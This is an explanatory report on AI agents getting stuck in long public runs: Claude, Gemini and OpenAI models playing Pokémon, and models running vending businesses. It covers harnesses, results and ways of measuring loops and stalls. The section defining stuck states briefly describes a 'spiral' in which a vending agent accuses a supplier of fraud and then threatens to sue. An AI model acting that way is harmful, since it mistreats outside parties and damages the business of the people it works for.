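# How AI agents got stuck in public long-running experiments: Pokémon streams and vending businesses

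## The experiments and how they were run

Since February 2025, large language models, the kind of AI program behind chatbots such as Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, have played old Pokémon video games on public livestreams that last for weeks. Over the same period, researchers put language models in charge of vending businesses, first in a simulation and then in a real office. The models had to pursue one goal through thousands of decisions, mostly without human help, and many of them spent days or weeks making no progress.

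A language model by itself only turns text and images into text. To play a game or run a shop, it needs software, called a harness, that shows it the situation, gives it tools and carries out the actions it chooses. An agent is a language model that acts repeatedly through tools, seeing the result of each action before it picks the next. A run is one continuous attempt from the starting state.

### What the game asks of a player

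Pokémon Red came out in Japan in 1996 for the Game Boy, Nintendo's handheld console. Pokémon Blue is nearly the same game, with a slightly different set of creatures to catch. The player steers a boy across a grid of square tiles, through towns, forests and caves, and builds a team of up to six creatures, called Pokémon, to fight those of other trainers. Fights are turn-based and played through menus. Eight of the opponents are gym leaders, who each give the player a badge when beaten. With all eight badges, the player can cross a last cave, Victory Road, and take on the Elite Four and the Champion in five hard fights in a row. The player finishes the game by winning these fights and entering the Hall of Fame.

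A Pokémon faints when it runs out of hit points. If the whole team faints, the player loses half their money and returns to the last Pokémon Center that healed the team. Most towns have a Pokémon Center, and healing there is free. The player keeps all badges and items, so letting the whole team faint can be a way out of a cave.

Some moves also work outside fights. CUT removes the small trees that block some paths, SURF carries the player over water, and STRENGTH lets the player push boulders. DIG takes the player out of a cave immediately, which can reset any boulders the player has moved there.

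The obstacles come in a loose order. Viridian Forest and Mt. Moon are mazes near the start. The Team Rocket Hideout comes after the third badge and has arrow tiles that send the player spinning and an elevator that needs a key. The gym of Erika, the fourth leader, is in the same town, behind a tree that only CUT removes. Silph Co. is an office tower with a Card Key on one of its many floors. The Safari Zone limits the number of steps per visit and contains SURF and a set of gold teeth that the player must trade for STRENGTH. In the Pokémon Mansion, switches open some barriers and close others. In Victory Road, the player must push boulders onto floor switches.

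### One step of a Pokémon agent

David Hershey of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, built the first of the Pokémon streams. *Claude Plays Pokemon*, his short guide to a stripped-down version of the program, describes a simple cycle. The game runs in an emulator, software that imitates a Game Boy on an ordinary computer. The harness takes a screenshot, reads some facts from the game's memory and sends both to the model. The model replies with an explanation in plain words and a command for the emulator. The harness carries out the command, and the cycle begins again. Each cycle is one step, which can include several button presses.

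A viewer's analysis of the original stream, also titled *Claude Plays Pokemon*, describes what the model received in early 2025. Each screenshot came with a text overlay listing the player's location and coordinates, money, badges and items, the condition of every Pokémon on the team, and the on-screen tiles the player could walk on. The model could respond by sending a list of button presses (up, up, right), naming a spot on the screen and letting a navigation tool find a route there, or editing its notes.

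A typical step appears in Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*. The model writes that a wild Zubat, a bat-like Pokémon, has appeared on the way to tile (24,24), decides to flee to save resources, and presses a button. Then it gets a new picture. It receives nothing between pictures, so it doesn't see the character walk or hear a bump when the character hits a tree.

The model can use only what fits in its context window, the limited amount of text and images it can process at once, so it does not remember earlier steps the way a player would. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first model on the stream, had a window of 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and a playthrough produces far more than that. When the history grew past a preset length, the harness prompted the model to write a detailed summary of its recent progress, deleted the history, and put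 the summary at the start of a new one.

Summarizing the history did not erase the notes, which were stored separately under four headings: current status, game progress, current objectives and inventory. An entry from Cerulean City, the town after Mt. Moon, listed the coordinates of the shops, the team's Pikachu as having 10 of its 36 hit points left, and a plan to heal the team before exploring further. After each summary, a second model call checked the notes for contradictions and outdated entries and sent its comments to the playing model.

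Google's Gemini played through much the same cycle. *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), the operator's page explaining his stream to viewers, divides each step into seven stages. The harness drew a grid over the screenshot, and the model could pass a hard problem to a second copy of Gemini before any button was pressed. Gemini 2.5 Pro can take in more than a million tokens, but the harness replaced old messages with a summary about every 100 actions because long histories cost more to process. In June 2025 the harness did not yet let the model write notes, though the operator had listed this as a possible addition, with a question mark.

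The vending agents work the same way, but without pictures. They receive text, such as emails and stock figures, and act by placing orders, setting prices and sending messages.

### Who ran the experiments, and why

Hershey helps Anthropic's customers build agents, and he told Engadget that he wanted a place to see how Claude handles very long tasks. He began the Pokémon project on the side around June 2024. At first, it was notable if Claude left the character's house and found Professor Oak, who hands out the first Pokémon. Hershey remembers spending "some ungodly number of hours tinkering" to get that far. He returned to the game with each major new model, and colleagues followed along in an internal chat channel. In February 2025, The Information quoted him as saying he suspected that even the newest model would not finish the game.

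That model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic made the game part of its launch. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), published on 24 February, charted the progress of successive Claude models, from Claude 3.0 Sonnet, which never left the starting house, to 3.7 Sonnet, which beat three gym leaders. This was advertising as well as research, since the company presented the result as a sign of what its models could do as agents in general. The public stream, Claude Plays Pokémon, opened the same week on Twitch, a site for live video. Hershey deliberately gave Claude little help. Programming a route through the game would only have tested whether Claude follows instructions, which he already knew it does.

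Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no ties to Google, started Gemini Plays Pokémon because he thought Claude's harness had many shortcomings and wanted to find out how far a model would get with the right tools. He chose Blue because Claude was already playing Red and because Blue had been his first Pokémon game. According to Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the purpose of the first run was to develop, live on stream, a harness that could get through the entire game.

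Zhang therefore changed the software during the run. For example, he limited the model's use of items for escaping from caves, according to The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue*. He said he gave only one direct hint, that the player had to talk to a certain Team Rocket member twice to get the elevator key. For the second run, he kept the harness fixed and promised to intervene only if a limit of the system itself made progress impossible. That run started on 22 May 2025 so that viewers could watch it alongside a new Claude run. Zhang asked them not to treat the pair as a benchmark. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* likewise notes that the two models were not playing under the same conditions.

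OpenAI's models followed on another Twitch channel, GPT_Plays_Pokemon. *Livestream*, the announcement on OpenAI's forum, invited people to watch o3, which reasons at length before answering, plan its moves, analyze the map and save information to memory. One early viewer there complained that o3 had just spent five minutes walking six tiles left and right.

The vending experiments began at almost the same time and for a related reason. In February 2025 Andon Labs, a small company that tests AI agents, published Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model manages a vending machine over many months of simulated time. Each task is easy, and the benchmark tests whether the model can keep doing such tasks sensibly for that long. Anthropic and Andon Labs then set up Project Vend, in which Claude ran a small real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office from the spring of 2025. The customers were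 employees, and the two companies wanted to learn how a model would manage a business with real money and people who could talk back to it.

### How the Pokémon runs turned out

Claude's stream made the slowest progress, and restarting the game with new models made little difference for most of 2025. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon*, a viewer's account from December 2025, reports that four later models got to the same part of the story faster than Claude 3.7 Sonnet had, but no further. They were stuck for months at the Team Rocket Hideout and Erika's gym.

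Claude Opus 4.5 got past both. When *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 Follow-up* appeared in early 2026, the model had won all eight badges and was trying to solve the boulder puzzles in Victory Road. Opus 4.6 reached the same cave in a small fraction of the steps but stayed there for months. Opus 4.7, which could see the floor switches, finished the game in May 2026, more than a year after the stream began.

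By then models from Google and OpenAI had finished several times, with harnesses that mostly gave them more help. TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* gives 6,470 steps for GPT-5 and 18,184 for o3. These are steps of the agent, not paces of the character as TechRadar assumes. GPT-5 needed about seven days, or a minute and a half per step, which is too slow for a single pace.

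Both companies' models also moved on to Pokémon Crystal, a sequel from 2000 with 16 badges and about twice as much to do. Zhang raced two generations of Gemini in it and wrote up the race in *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”*, the newer model had won every badge and a seven-hour final battle by the time the older one had four badges.

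Two results came after Opus 4.7's. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the launch announcement of 9 June 2026, includes a time-lapse of Fable 5 finishing Pokémon FireRed, a 2004 remake of Red, from screenshots alone. The model had no map, navigation aid or data from the game's memory, whereas earlier Claude models had struggled with FireRed even with extra tools. In *I replicated the vision-only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased*, a blogger who set out to repeat the test infers from Anthropic's wording that Fable 5 also had no zoom tool or stored screenshots.

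The other result comes from Jev, which is not a language model and picks its moves from a list of choices. Downing (2026), in *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red*, reported in September that Jev had finished the game in under a week, although Claude Opus 5, a language model, had to coach it through dead ends.

| Date | Model | Game | Outcome | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to May 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Red | Several stalled runs, none finished; three badges at best, after about 35,000 steps | *Claude Plays Pokemon* |
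| 2 May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Blue | Finished in 813 hours, with changes to the harness on the way | Google |
| From 22 May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Blue | Finished in 406.5 hours with a fixed harness | Google |
| May to November 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 | Red | None got further in the story than 3.7 Sonnet | *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* |
| By August 2025 | o3 | Red | Finished in 18,184 steps, over 15 days | TechRadar |
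| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Red | Finished in 6,470 steps, about seven days | TechRadar |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5.1 | Crystal | Finished in 9,454 steps and 108 hours | *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Crystal | Finished with all 16 badges | Quantum Zeitgeist |
| November 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Red | Eight badges; halted in Victory Road at 230,000 steps | *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 Follow-up* |
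| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Red | In Victory Road after about 30,000 steps; halted there | Twitch stream |
| About March 2026 | Gemini | Blue | Finished with a much weaker harness, closer to Claude's | Twitch stream |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Red | Finished | Twitch stream |
| June 2026 (announced) | Claude Fable 5 | FireRed | Finished from screenshots alone | Anthropic |
| September 2026 (reported) | Jev, not a language model | Red | Finished in under a week, with coaching from Claude Opus 5 | Downing |

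The models cannot be ranked by step count, because a step differed from run to run. Gemini 2.5 Pro's first run took 106,505 steps at about 27 seconds each, while GPT-5.1 took about 41 seconds per step. Opus 4.7 could queue more button presses in a single step than earlier Claude models, which lowers its step count even if it plays no better. As of December 2025, nobody had run all the models through a full game on one harness. According to a comment under *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon*, doing so would have taken too much time and money, and each of the three main operators had free tokens only for one company's models.

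## What counts as being stuck, and how to measure it

An agent is stuck when it keeps acting for a long time without reaching a new milestone, although one is reachable. A milestone is a fixed point of progress, such as winning a badge or leaving a cave. A high step count can mean that an agent got stuck, or only that it plays slowly.

A milestone is reachable if some sequence of button presses leads to it from the current position, even if the model can't find that sequence. If reachability depended on the model's ability, no agent could be stuck on something too hard for it. Opus 4.5, for example, would not count as stuck in Victory Road, where it could not see the floor switches.

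How long an agent can search before it counts as stuck depends on how much there is to search. An agent may need thousands of steps to find one item in a large building, and it is still exploring as long as it keeps ruling out places and actions. A reasonable limit is the time a systematic search would take. Opus 4.6 solved its first boulder puzzle in Victory Road by pushing the boulder onto every tile it could, which was slow but ruled out a tile with each attempt. In Silph Co., Opus 4.5 kept rechecking floors because it lost track of its search and ignored the item it needed, so more time did not reliably bring it closer.

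The choice of milestones also matters. *SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori et al., 2026), a set of tests in which models try to finish games quickly, uses 13 milestones before the first badge in Pokémon Red and Blue. If badges were the only milestones, even a good player would go a long time without reaching one.

### Loops and spirals

A loop is a stuck state in which the agent repeats the same few actions or visits the same few places. Software that detects loops needs a narrower rule. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counts a step as a loop if the agent repeats an earlier tool call with identical arguments and gets the same observation as before. Walking into the same wall twice would be a loop, but pressing A repeatedly during a conversation would not, as long as new text appears each time.

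*Stop Going in Circles* (2026) describes a similar check that runs before the agent acts. The software counts how often the proposed action has come up with the same facts, such as the agent's location and inventory. It leaves out the step number and the growing history because they change even when the agent is in a loop.

Going back to a place can also be useful, as when a player returns to a fork in a cave to try the other tunnel. *TIDE* (2026) therefore counts a round trip as a loop only if the agent immediately repeats it. Its loop ratio is the share of actions in these repeats. On FrozenLake, a small grid puzzle, the ratio was 32.0% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model, and 0.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro needed more than 100,000 steps to finish Pokémon Blue the first time, so a model that rarely loops in short puzzles can still be very slow in a long game.

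Looping is a warning sign, but many agents recover from it. Across the six models that Chen and colleagues compared, 59.5% of runs with at least one loop failed on average, against 33.4% of runs without any. Some of the gap may come from the tasks, since a hard task can cause both loops and failure.

An agent can also be stuck without looping in this narrow sense. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) measures repeated actions and repeated reasoning separately. An action counts as repeated if the agent makes the same call at least three times in a row, and reasoning counts as stagnant if consecutive passages overlap by more than 75% in wording. One model repeated actions in 28.9% of samples but had stagnant reasoning in 55.3%, so it often repeated its reasoning while varying its actions.

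Opus 4.5 did something similar at Erika's gym. According to *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon*, it spent about 8,000 steps circling the top of the building, trying to walk through walls and cut through the roof. A detector that looks for exact repeats could miss much of this, because the model kept choosing different tiles. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) uses a broader test, in which a language model reads the record of a run and marks the agent as stuck if it enters a loop or makes no meaningful progress for several steps.

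A spiral is a stuck state in which each response moves further from the task. A vending agent might ask a supplier about a late delivery, then accuse the supplier of fraud, then threaten to sue. A loop mostly wastes time because the agent ends up where it began, but in a spiral the agent's own messages can make the situation worse, and they give it more alarming text to respond to.

### Positions that cannot be won

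Pokémon Red and Blue contain at least one dead end. The Cutting Room Floor's *Bugs:Pokémon Red and Blue* explains that the player must pay 500 Poké Dollars to enter the Safari Zone, which holds SURF and the gold teeth. A player can no longer finish the game if they have no money, nothing to sell, no trainers left to beat and no Meowth that knows Pay Day, a move that earns money. An agent in this position isn't stuck in the sense used here, because no sequence of button presses would help and it needs a reset. The makers fixed the problem in Pokémon Yellow, a later version, by letting players in for less.

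Other positions only look hopeless, and an agent that gives up in one has misjudged it. Glitch City Wiki's *Trapped in Pokémon Mansion oversight* describes a burglar who walks left and right on the third floor of the Pokémon Mansion. If the player fights him while he stands in front of a certain gap, he stops moving and blocks the way out, even after the player restarts from a saved game. The player can still leave by using DIG or an Escape Rope, or by letting the whole team faint.

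### Three hard cases

An agent that wanders without a plan may still find the exit by luck. Opus 4.5 spent weeks in Silph Co. before it picked up the Card Key on one trip for no obvious reason. It counts as stuck until then, because the definition covers only what has already happened. Viewers declared the run doomed several times before the model got through.

An agent may also leave an obstacle and solve it later. Opus 4.5 gave up on Erika's gym after about four days and went to the Team Rocket Hideout. It came back more than 13,000 steps later and found the right tree almost immediately. Counting from the first attempt to the solution gives over 21,000 steps, but the model was stuck at the gym for only about 8,000 of them. It spent the rest away from the gym and finished the Hideout in that time, although it lost about 9,000 steps there to one set of arrow tiles. Measuring the time between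 entering and leaving a dungeon would be especially misleading for Opus 4.7, which often walked out when it ran into trouble and did something else first.

The agent may also be right that a task is impossible for now, in which case it is stuck only if it could be doing something else that would help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's second run ended at about 35,000 steps because the model never worked out that it had to talk to a character named Bill. It kept entering the same buildings and complained that the game might be broken. None of the routes it tried could have worked, but it was stuck because it could have talked to Bill. Opus 4.5 handled a similar problem better. It had left the Safari Zone without the gold teeth it needed for STRENGTH, but when it realized this, it went back and quickly found them. A vending agent that waits for a late delivery isn't stuck if there is nothing else for it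 to do.

### Hours, steps and button presses

Hours measure how long viewers wait, which depends heavily on how long the model reasons and how fast its servers respond. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Pokémon streams freeze the game while the model reasons. In the run described in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, Fable 5 took six hours and 45 minutes for 2,000 steps, while the game's own clock advanced by about 19 minutes.

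Steps are useful for studying stuck states because they count how many times the model could check the result of its actions and change course. But a step can contain one button press or many. Fable 5 averaged 3.3 presses per call in that run. On the same harness, Opus 4.8 never sent more than three presses per call, and a smaller Qwen model sent only one in 60% of its calls. At Fable 5's average, 2,000 calls contain 6,600 presses, so a model that sent one press per call would need 6,600 calls to walk the same route.

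Counting button presses tracks what happens in the game more closely. The count shows whether the character took a direct route, but not how many decisions the agent made along the way. Pressing A to advance a conversation also counts the same as taking a step down a corridor.

Different measures can rank the same agents differently. Karten and colleagues ran a contest in which agents had to beat the first gym leader in Pokémon Emerald, and the game kept running while they decided what to do. The winning team's agent finished in 40 minutes and 13 seconds with 1,608 steps. The fifth-fastest team's agent used the fewest steps, 649, but took longer over each decision.

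Opus 4.7's longer queues of button presses make its step counts look better, as does another change to the harness, which let it press A several times in one step during conversations and menus. One follower of the stream guessed that Opus 4.7 needed more presses than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress, and the step counts can't rule that out. Opus 4.7's win is better evidence of improvement than its step counts.

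Counting game frames, the images that the console draws about 60 times a second, avoids some of these problems. The count doesn't depend on how the harness groups button presses or, if the game pauses while the model thinks, on how long the model takes. Fujinuma and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 won the first badge in Pokémon Blue after 160,021 frames, GPT-5.6 Sol after 283,474 and Grok 4.6 after 477,140. The human record is about 40,435. That is roughly 45 minutes of play for Opus 5 and 11 for the record holder. All three models would have received the same score on a test that measured only whether they won the badge.

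### Where Opus 4.5's steps went

Steps work best for comparing parts of a single run, where the model and the harness stay mostly the same. Opus 4.5's run halted in Victory Road after about 230,000 steps, which were spread very unevenly across different parts of the run.

| Part of the run | Steps (approximate) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Everything before Silph Co. | 29,000 | 13% |
| Silph Co. | 50,000 | 22% |
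| Safari Zone | 8,000 | 3% |
| Pokémon Mansion, on Cinnabar Island | 112,000 | 49% |
| Everything else, including Victory Road | 31,000 | 13% |

Silph Co. and the Mansion together took 162,000 steps, about 70% of the run. Some of these were necessary, since any player has to search both buildings. But the first 29,000 steps also included delays of 8,000 steps at Erika's gym and 9,000 at the arrow tiles. These four places account for almost 180,000 steps, which leaves about 50,000 for the rest of the game up to and including the boulder puzzles.

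Opus 4.5 averaged about 29,000 steps per badge, but it got through much of the game at a fair pace and nearly stopped in a few places. This unevenness distorts comparisons between models. Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps, which makes it look more than seven times as fast. But most of the difference comes from Silph Co. and the Mansion, so it is a poor measure of how much better Opus 4.6 was at ordinary play.

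Predictions from average speed are just as unreliable. The blogger who tested Fable 5 compared the 19 minutes on the game's clock with a human playthrough of about 25 hours and estimated that the whole game would take tens of thousands of steps, but that ratio gives about 158,000. The blogger also warned that the estimate assumes a constant pace, although models are known to slow down in Mt. Moon, Silph Co. and Victory Road.

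When a few obstacles cause most of the delay, luck has a large effect on the total. If Opus 4.5 had picked up the Card Key on its first pass, its total would have been tens of thousands of steps lower. Karten and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the same harness, took between about six and a half and almost 21 hours just to reach the first gym leader in Emerald. Most of the public Pokémon results come from a single run per model. For such a run, step counts for each milestone are more informative than the total.

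### How long people take

Critics of the early Claude stream often compared it with the 26 hours that an average person supposedly needs to finish Pokémon Red. The number comes from HowLongToBeat, a website where players report their own times, and Game Rant gives the same figure for the main story of Red and Blue. One reader of an early analysis objected that these times come from committed players, who finished the game and bothered to report it. He doubted that even half of the people who have played a Pokémon game have completed one.

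People who get stuck and give up don't appear in such averages. Another reader remembered being unable to leave the first room of Pokémon Red at age eight or nine, where Claude 3.0 Sonnet also got stuck. To leave, the player has to stand on a mat on the floor and press down. Other players reported the same problem. The mat is easier to notice in the FireRed remake. In *On getting unstuck*, written after Opus 4.7's win, a blogger recalls being stuck for months in a game based on *The Hobbit* and for years in *Final Fantasy X*, where he couldn't solve one puzzle even with a printed walkthrough.

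These stories show that people get stuck too, but not that they get stuck in the same way. A child who is stuck for years spends most of that time doing other things, while Opus 4.5 made about 8,000 decisions at Erika's gym over four days. One player who had gone through several games as a child without understanding English said he would start to try something else after failing a battle five times in much the same way. A commenter on the blogger's post argued that Claude is worse at this kind of problem than most small children.

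Children playing the game can ask a parent, look up the answer or stop playing, and Claude could do none of these. But Claude had an advantage over most children because it had read walkthroughs of the game during training.

Karten and colleagues compare humans and models more carefully over a short part of Emerald. Average human players needed an hour and 22 minutes to beat the first gym leader, and a top speedrunner needed 18 minutes. The fastest language model on the researchers' own harness, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged about two hours and 24 minutes. This is good evidence about pace, but the test ends before the kind of large dungeon where Claude lost most of its time. For studying stuck states, it would be more useful to know how often people repeat a failed approach before they change it, but the evidence on that is still anecdotal.

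## Seeing the screen and finding a way through space

Models often got stuck when the way forward was visible on screen. The character would walk past a tree, a tile or a staircase for hours, and viewers tended to blame poor vision, with good reason in the case of the early models. *Research Notes*, an anonymous experimenter's account from April 2025, argued that poor vision had almost certainly ended the Claude run then on stream, because Claude couldn't tell trees that the move CUT removes from ordinary ones.

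A model can walk past a tree it could cut for several reasons. It may not recognize that the tree can be cut, it may be able to recognize the tree but fail to notice it while searching for something else, or it may know where the tree is but be unable to plan a route to it. Better vision would help with recognition but would do little for route planning.

Two observations from a hobbyist who tested models on FireRed show the difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model than Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly wrote that its character was at (8,2) and that the person it wanted to talk to was below, at (8,3), but it then moved up to (8,1) to talk to him. The hobbyist also found that mentioning a feature, such as the red mat at an exit, often got a model to use it, even without saying where it was. A model that responds to such a hint can recognize the mat but had not picked it out before.

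### Three models on the same screens

*Research Notes* tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 on one harness, adapted from Hershey's public version. All three models received the same information in slightly different formats. For example, o3 did not consistently read text returned by a tool call, so the harness sent that text in a separate message. Each screenshot had coordinates written on it and colored squares over the tiles: red for tiles the character could not enter, cyan for walkable tiles and maroon for people.

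Even with this help, the models misidentified much of what was on the screen. The game begins in a bedroom with stairs in the back right corner. The models usually headed for the bed or a potted plant, stating confidently that the stairs were there. They then wandered for 50 to 70 actions or more until they hit the real stairs by accident. Only o3 ever went straight to the stairs, in one of several attempts. When Claude had to draw a text map while standing in tall grass in Viridian Forest, it drew almost solid forest. Gemini did somewhat better than Claude and spotted exit mats and Pokémon Centers more reliably.

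Poor recognition doesn't explain everything the experimenter saw. The models would try to enter a building from every side, sometimes for about 200 actions, then write that they could see the door after looking carefully, and walk in. They could evidently recognize a door at least some of the time, but had not looked for one until then.

To take vision out of the problem, the experimenter also replaced the screenshot with a collision map, data from the game's memory that shows which tiles block the character. Almost none of the models could turn it into a usable map of the area. Even with labeled grids and an explanation of how coordinates work, all three were "hopeless" at any route more complicated than a straight line. The navigation tool on Claude's stream had partly hidden this weakness by finding routes for the model.

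Telling Claude which search method to use had a big effect. When Claude went too long without progress, the harness marked every tile Claude had visited with a blue square, which did little by itself. In Viridian Forest, the experimenter then told Claude to use the squares for a depth-first search, a standard programming technique that follows one path to its end, then goes back to the last fork and tries the next. Claude made a credible attempt but lost confidence just short of the exit.

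Words could also mislead a model about directions. On the stream, Claude had trouble boarding the S.S. Anne, which the player enters by walking down the screen. It had read an instruction to go "up the gangplank" and noted that it should press up.

These short, informal runs covered only the early part of the game. Partly because 2,000 steps cost about $30, the experimenter spent much of the time testing what helped the models instead of letting them play on. The runs are still useful because all three models used nearly the same harness. The experimenter was not convinced that Gemini played better than Claude under these conditions, although Gemini had got further on its own stream. The harness on that stream labeled the trees that CUT removes, so Gemini did not have to rely on its vision to get past them.

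### Erika's gym

Claude 3.7 Sonnet probably could not pick out the tree in front of Erika's gym from the many others around it. The model had already cut down a tree to reach the third gym, but that one stood fairly isolated.

Opus 4.5 could see much better. It had little trouble finding doors, identified gyms and Pokémon Centers as soon as they appeared, and could tell Erika from the other people in her gym. It also recognized that getting into the gym involved CUT, so it tried to cut through the roof during the four days it spent circling the building.

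A long-time viewer described Opus 4.5 walking past the clearly visible tree while looking for an open path. It showed no sign of noticing the tree. Minutes later, after giving up on an open path, it spotted the tree on the way back. The tree looked the same both times, but the model was now looking for something else. The viewer compared this to inattentional blindness, in which people concentrating on one thing miss another in front of them. In the best-known example, people watching a basketball game overlook someone in a gorilla suit.

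The viewer suspected that the model's attention mechanism, the part of the network that weighs which inputs matter for the next word, filters out inputs that seem irrelevant to the current goal. This is a guess, since nobody has reported looking inside the model during these steps. Opus 4.5 may also have been unreliable at recognizing this kind of tree, succeeding on some passes and failing on others for no particular reason, and a single pass isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

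After Opus 4.5 came back from the Team Rocket Hideout and found the tree, it took a few more hours to notice the trees inside the gym that block the way to Erika, even though it had just cut one down to get in. It mostly failed to look for them. Poor vision in the usual sense doesn't explain this well, because the model could recognize such a tree and the route past it was short.

### The arrow tiles in the Rocket Hideout

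A pattern is easier to see in the Hideout, where Opus 4.5 kept returning to the same spot. The only way forward was over two left-pointing arrow tiles just to the character's left. The model was trying to reach an elevator that it had correctly placed to the right and even treated as visible. According to the viewer, it visited the spot dozens of times but seemed to detect the arrow tiles on fewer than five of those visits. This accounted for the 9,000 steps it lost in the Hideout.

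Near the elevator, Opus 4.5 also confused the arrow tiles with green boxes and tried to step onto the boxes. Elsewhere it could usually tell the two apart. Unreliable vision alone should have caused mistakes throughout the building, so their clustering near the goal suggests that the goal affected what the model reported seeing. This evidence is one viewer's impression, though, and nobody has published a count of the mistakes in each part of the building.

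After hours of searching, the model began to report elevators that did not exist. Beside the arrow tiles, it mistook a gray wall for the elevator. It had seen the real elevator earlier, which did lie in that direction. The game's elevator is hard to recognize, and a reader of the viewer's account called it a "weird rug thing". The imagined elevators probably did more harm than an ordinary misreading would, because each one made the goal seem a few tiles to the right, while the only route to it began by going left.

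The harness may have added to the trouble. According to the stream's change log for Opus 4.5, as quoted by a reader named Levine, the harness now marked arrow tiles as not navigable so the navigation tool would not send the character onto one by accident. It also waited for the character to stop spinning before taking the next screenshot. Without that delay, a model could get a picture of a place the character was about to leave.

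Both changes made the Hideout easier overall, but at this spot the harness labeled the only way forward as an obstacle. A model that trusted the label would have had good reason to ignore the arrows. Nobody has run Opus 4.5 through the same spot without the label, so it is unknown how many of the 9,000 steps were due to it.

### The boulder switches in Victory Road

The game draws each floor switch in Victory Road as a circle on a single tile. Opus 4.5 pushed the boulders around without knowing where they should go. Opus 4.6 solved the first puzzle by trying every tile, but each later puzzle had more positions to try, and the model began to doubt that there was a switch at all. Opus 4.7, which finished the game, could identify the switches.

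Better vision is the obvious explanation for the difference. The viewer who described the tree at Erika's gym thought Opus 4.7 was only somewhat smarter than Opus 4.6 and that its vision was what let it finish the game, though this viewer had not followed Opus 4.6's run closely. Anthropic also advertised better vision when it released Opus 4.7 in April 2026. The model can take in images with more than three times as many pixels as earlier Claude models could.

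The higher limit can't have revealed new detail in Pokémon Red. A Game Boy screen has 160 by 144 pixels, about 23,000 in all, while the new limit is about 3.75 million. But models sometimes read a picture more accurately when it is enlarged, and Opus 4.7 may also have become better at reading images of any size.

Another viewer disputed that Opus 4.6 had been unable to see the switches, recalling that it and probably Opus 4.5 noticed that the tile looked different and considered what it might be. Opus 4.6 often assumed the tile was an item and ignored it, because it generally paid little attention to items. At other times it established that the tile was not an item but dismissed it as floor decoration. Occasionally it proposed finding the right tile before moving the boulder, but then got distracted by a ladder and went back to trying random positions or bumping into walls in search of hidden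 doors.

On this account, Opus 4.6 failed mainly at reasoning. If a boulder has to go on a particular tile and only one reachable tile looks different, that is the obvious one to try. The viewer thought poor visual memory contributed too, since a child who has got this far in the game remembers what items look like and won't mistake a switch for an item.

One detail gives this reading some support. Opus 4.6 wrote down what a switch looked like, and the note helped it with the puzzles that followed, but it later deleted the note while cleaning up its memory. The model's vision was the same with and without the note, so part of the problem was not knowing what to look for. However, this comes from one viewer's recollection of a very long stream, and that viewer was less sure about Opus 4.5.

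Both readings can be partly right, because noticing an odd tile is easier than recognizing it as a switch. With better vision, Opus 4.7 may have recognized the switch without needing a note. But it could still fail to plan a route after recognizing the switch. In one puzzle, it took nearly a day to realize that it should keep pushing the boulder left, even though its notes and saved screenshots showed that the switch was to the left.

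Besides seeing better, Opus 4.7 understood that other trainers start a fight when the player walks into their line of sight, and it could walk around trainers it saw on the screen. Opus 4.5 had treated these fights as more or less random.

Opus 4.7 may also have been lucky. Earlier Claude models had often used DIG when they got confused, which undid their progress. When Opus 4.7 received DIG, its team was full and none of its Pokémon could learn the move, and it later threw the item away to make room. One viewer considered this important luck, but another thought DIG would only have slowed the model down, since it kept good notes on the puzzles and had already solved some of them several times. Better vision very likely helped Opus 4.7 through Victory Road, but nobody can say how much, because each model had only one run and the runs differed in so many ways.

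### Zooming in and saving screenshots

Hershey gave Opus 4.7 two new visual tools, one for enlarging a selected part of the screen and one for saving all or part of a screenshot to look at again later. He probably added the zoom because of the trouble in Victory Road, but Opus 4.7 could see the switches there without it. The zoom was more useful in the Rocket Hideout, where it helped the model tell which way the arrows pointed.

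One viewer said that Opus 4.7 made little use of the zoom in the critical parts of the run. The viewer thought it mattered more that the model could press A several times in one step during menus and conversations. Running from wild Pokémon in Victory Road then took fewer steps and filled less of the context window.

The saved screenshots helped Opus 4.7 correct a mistake in Cerulean City. The stream uses a version of Pokémon Red with added color, and the roofs in this city are blue. In later Pokémon games, a blue roof means a shop and a red one means a Pokémon Center, so every model at first takes Cerulean's Pokémon Center for a shop. Opus 4.7 did the same, even though it could read "Poké" on the building. When it later came to a building labeled "Mart", it recalled its saved screenshot and concluded that the first building had probably been the Pokémon Center.

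Opus 4.7 still misread some things badly. In Silph Co. it mistook a door for a conveyor belt, so it couldn't work out where to use the Card Key and left for a while. The door does look a bit like a conveyor belt up close, but most people would have seen from the layout of the room that a conveyor belt there would make no sense.

### Finding the way on an unfamiliar map

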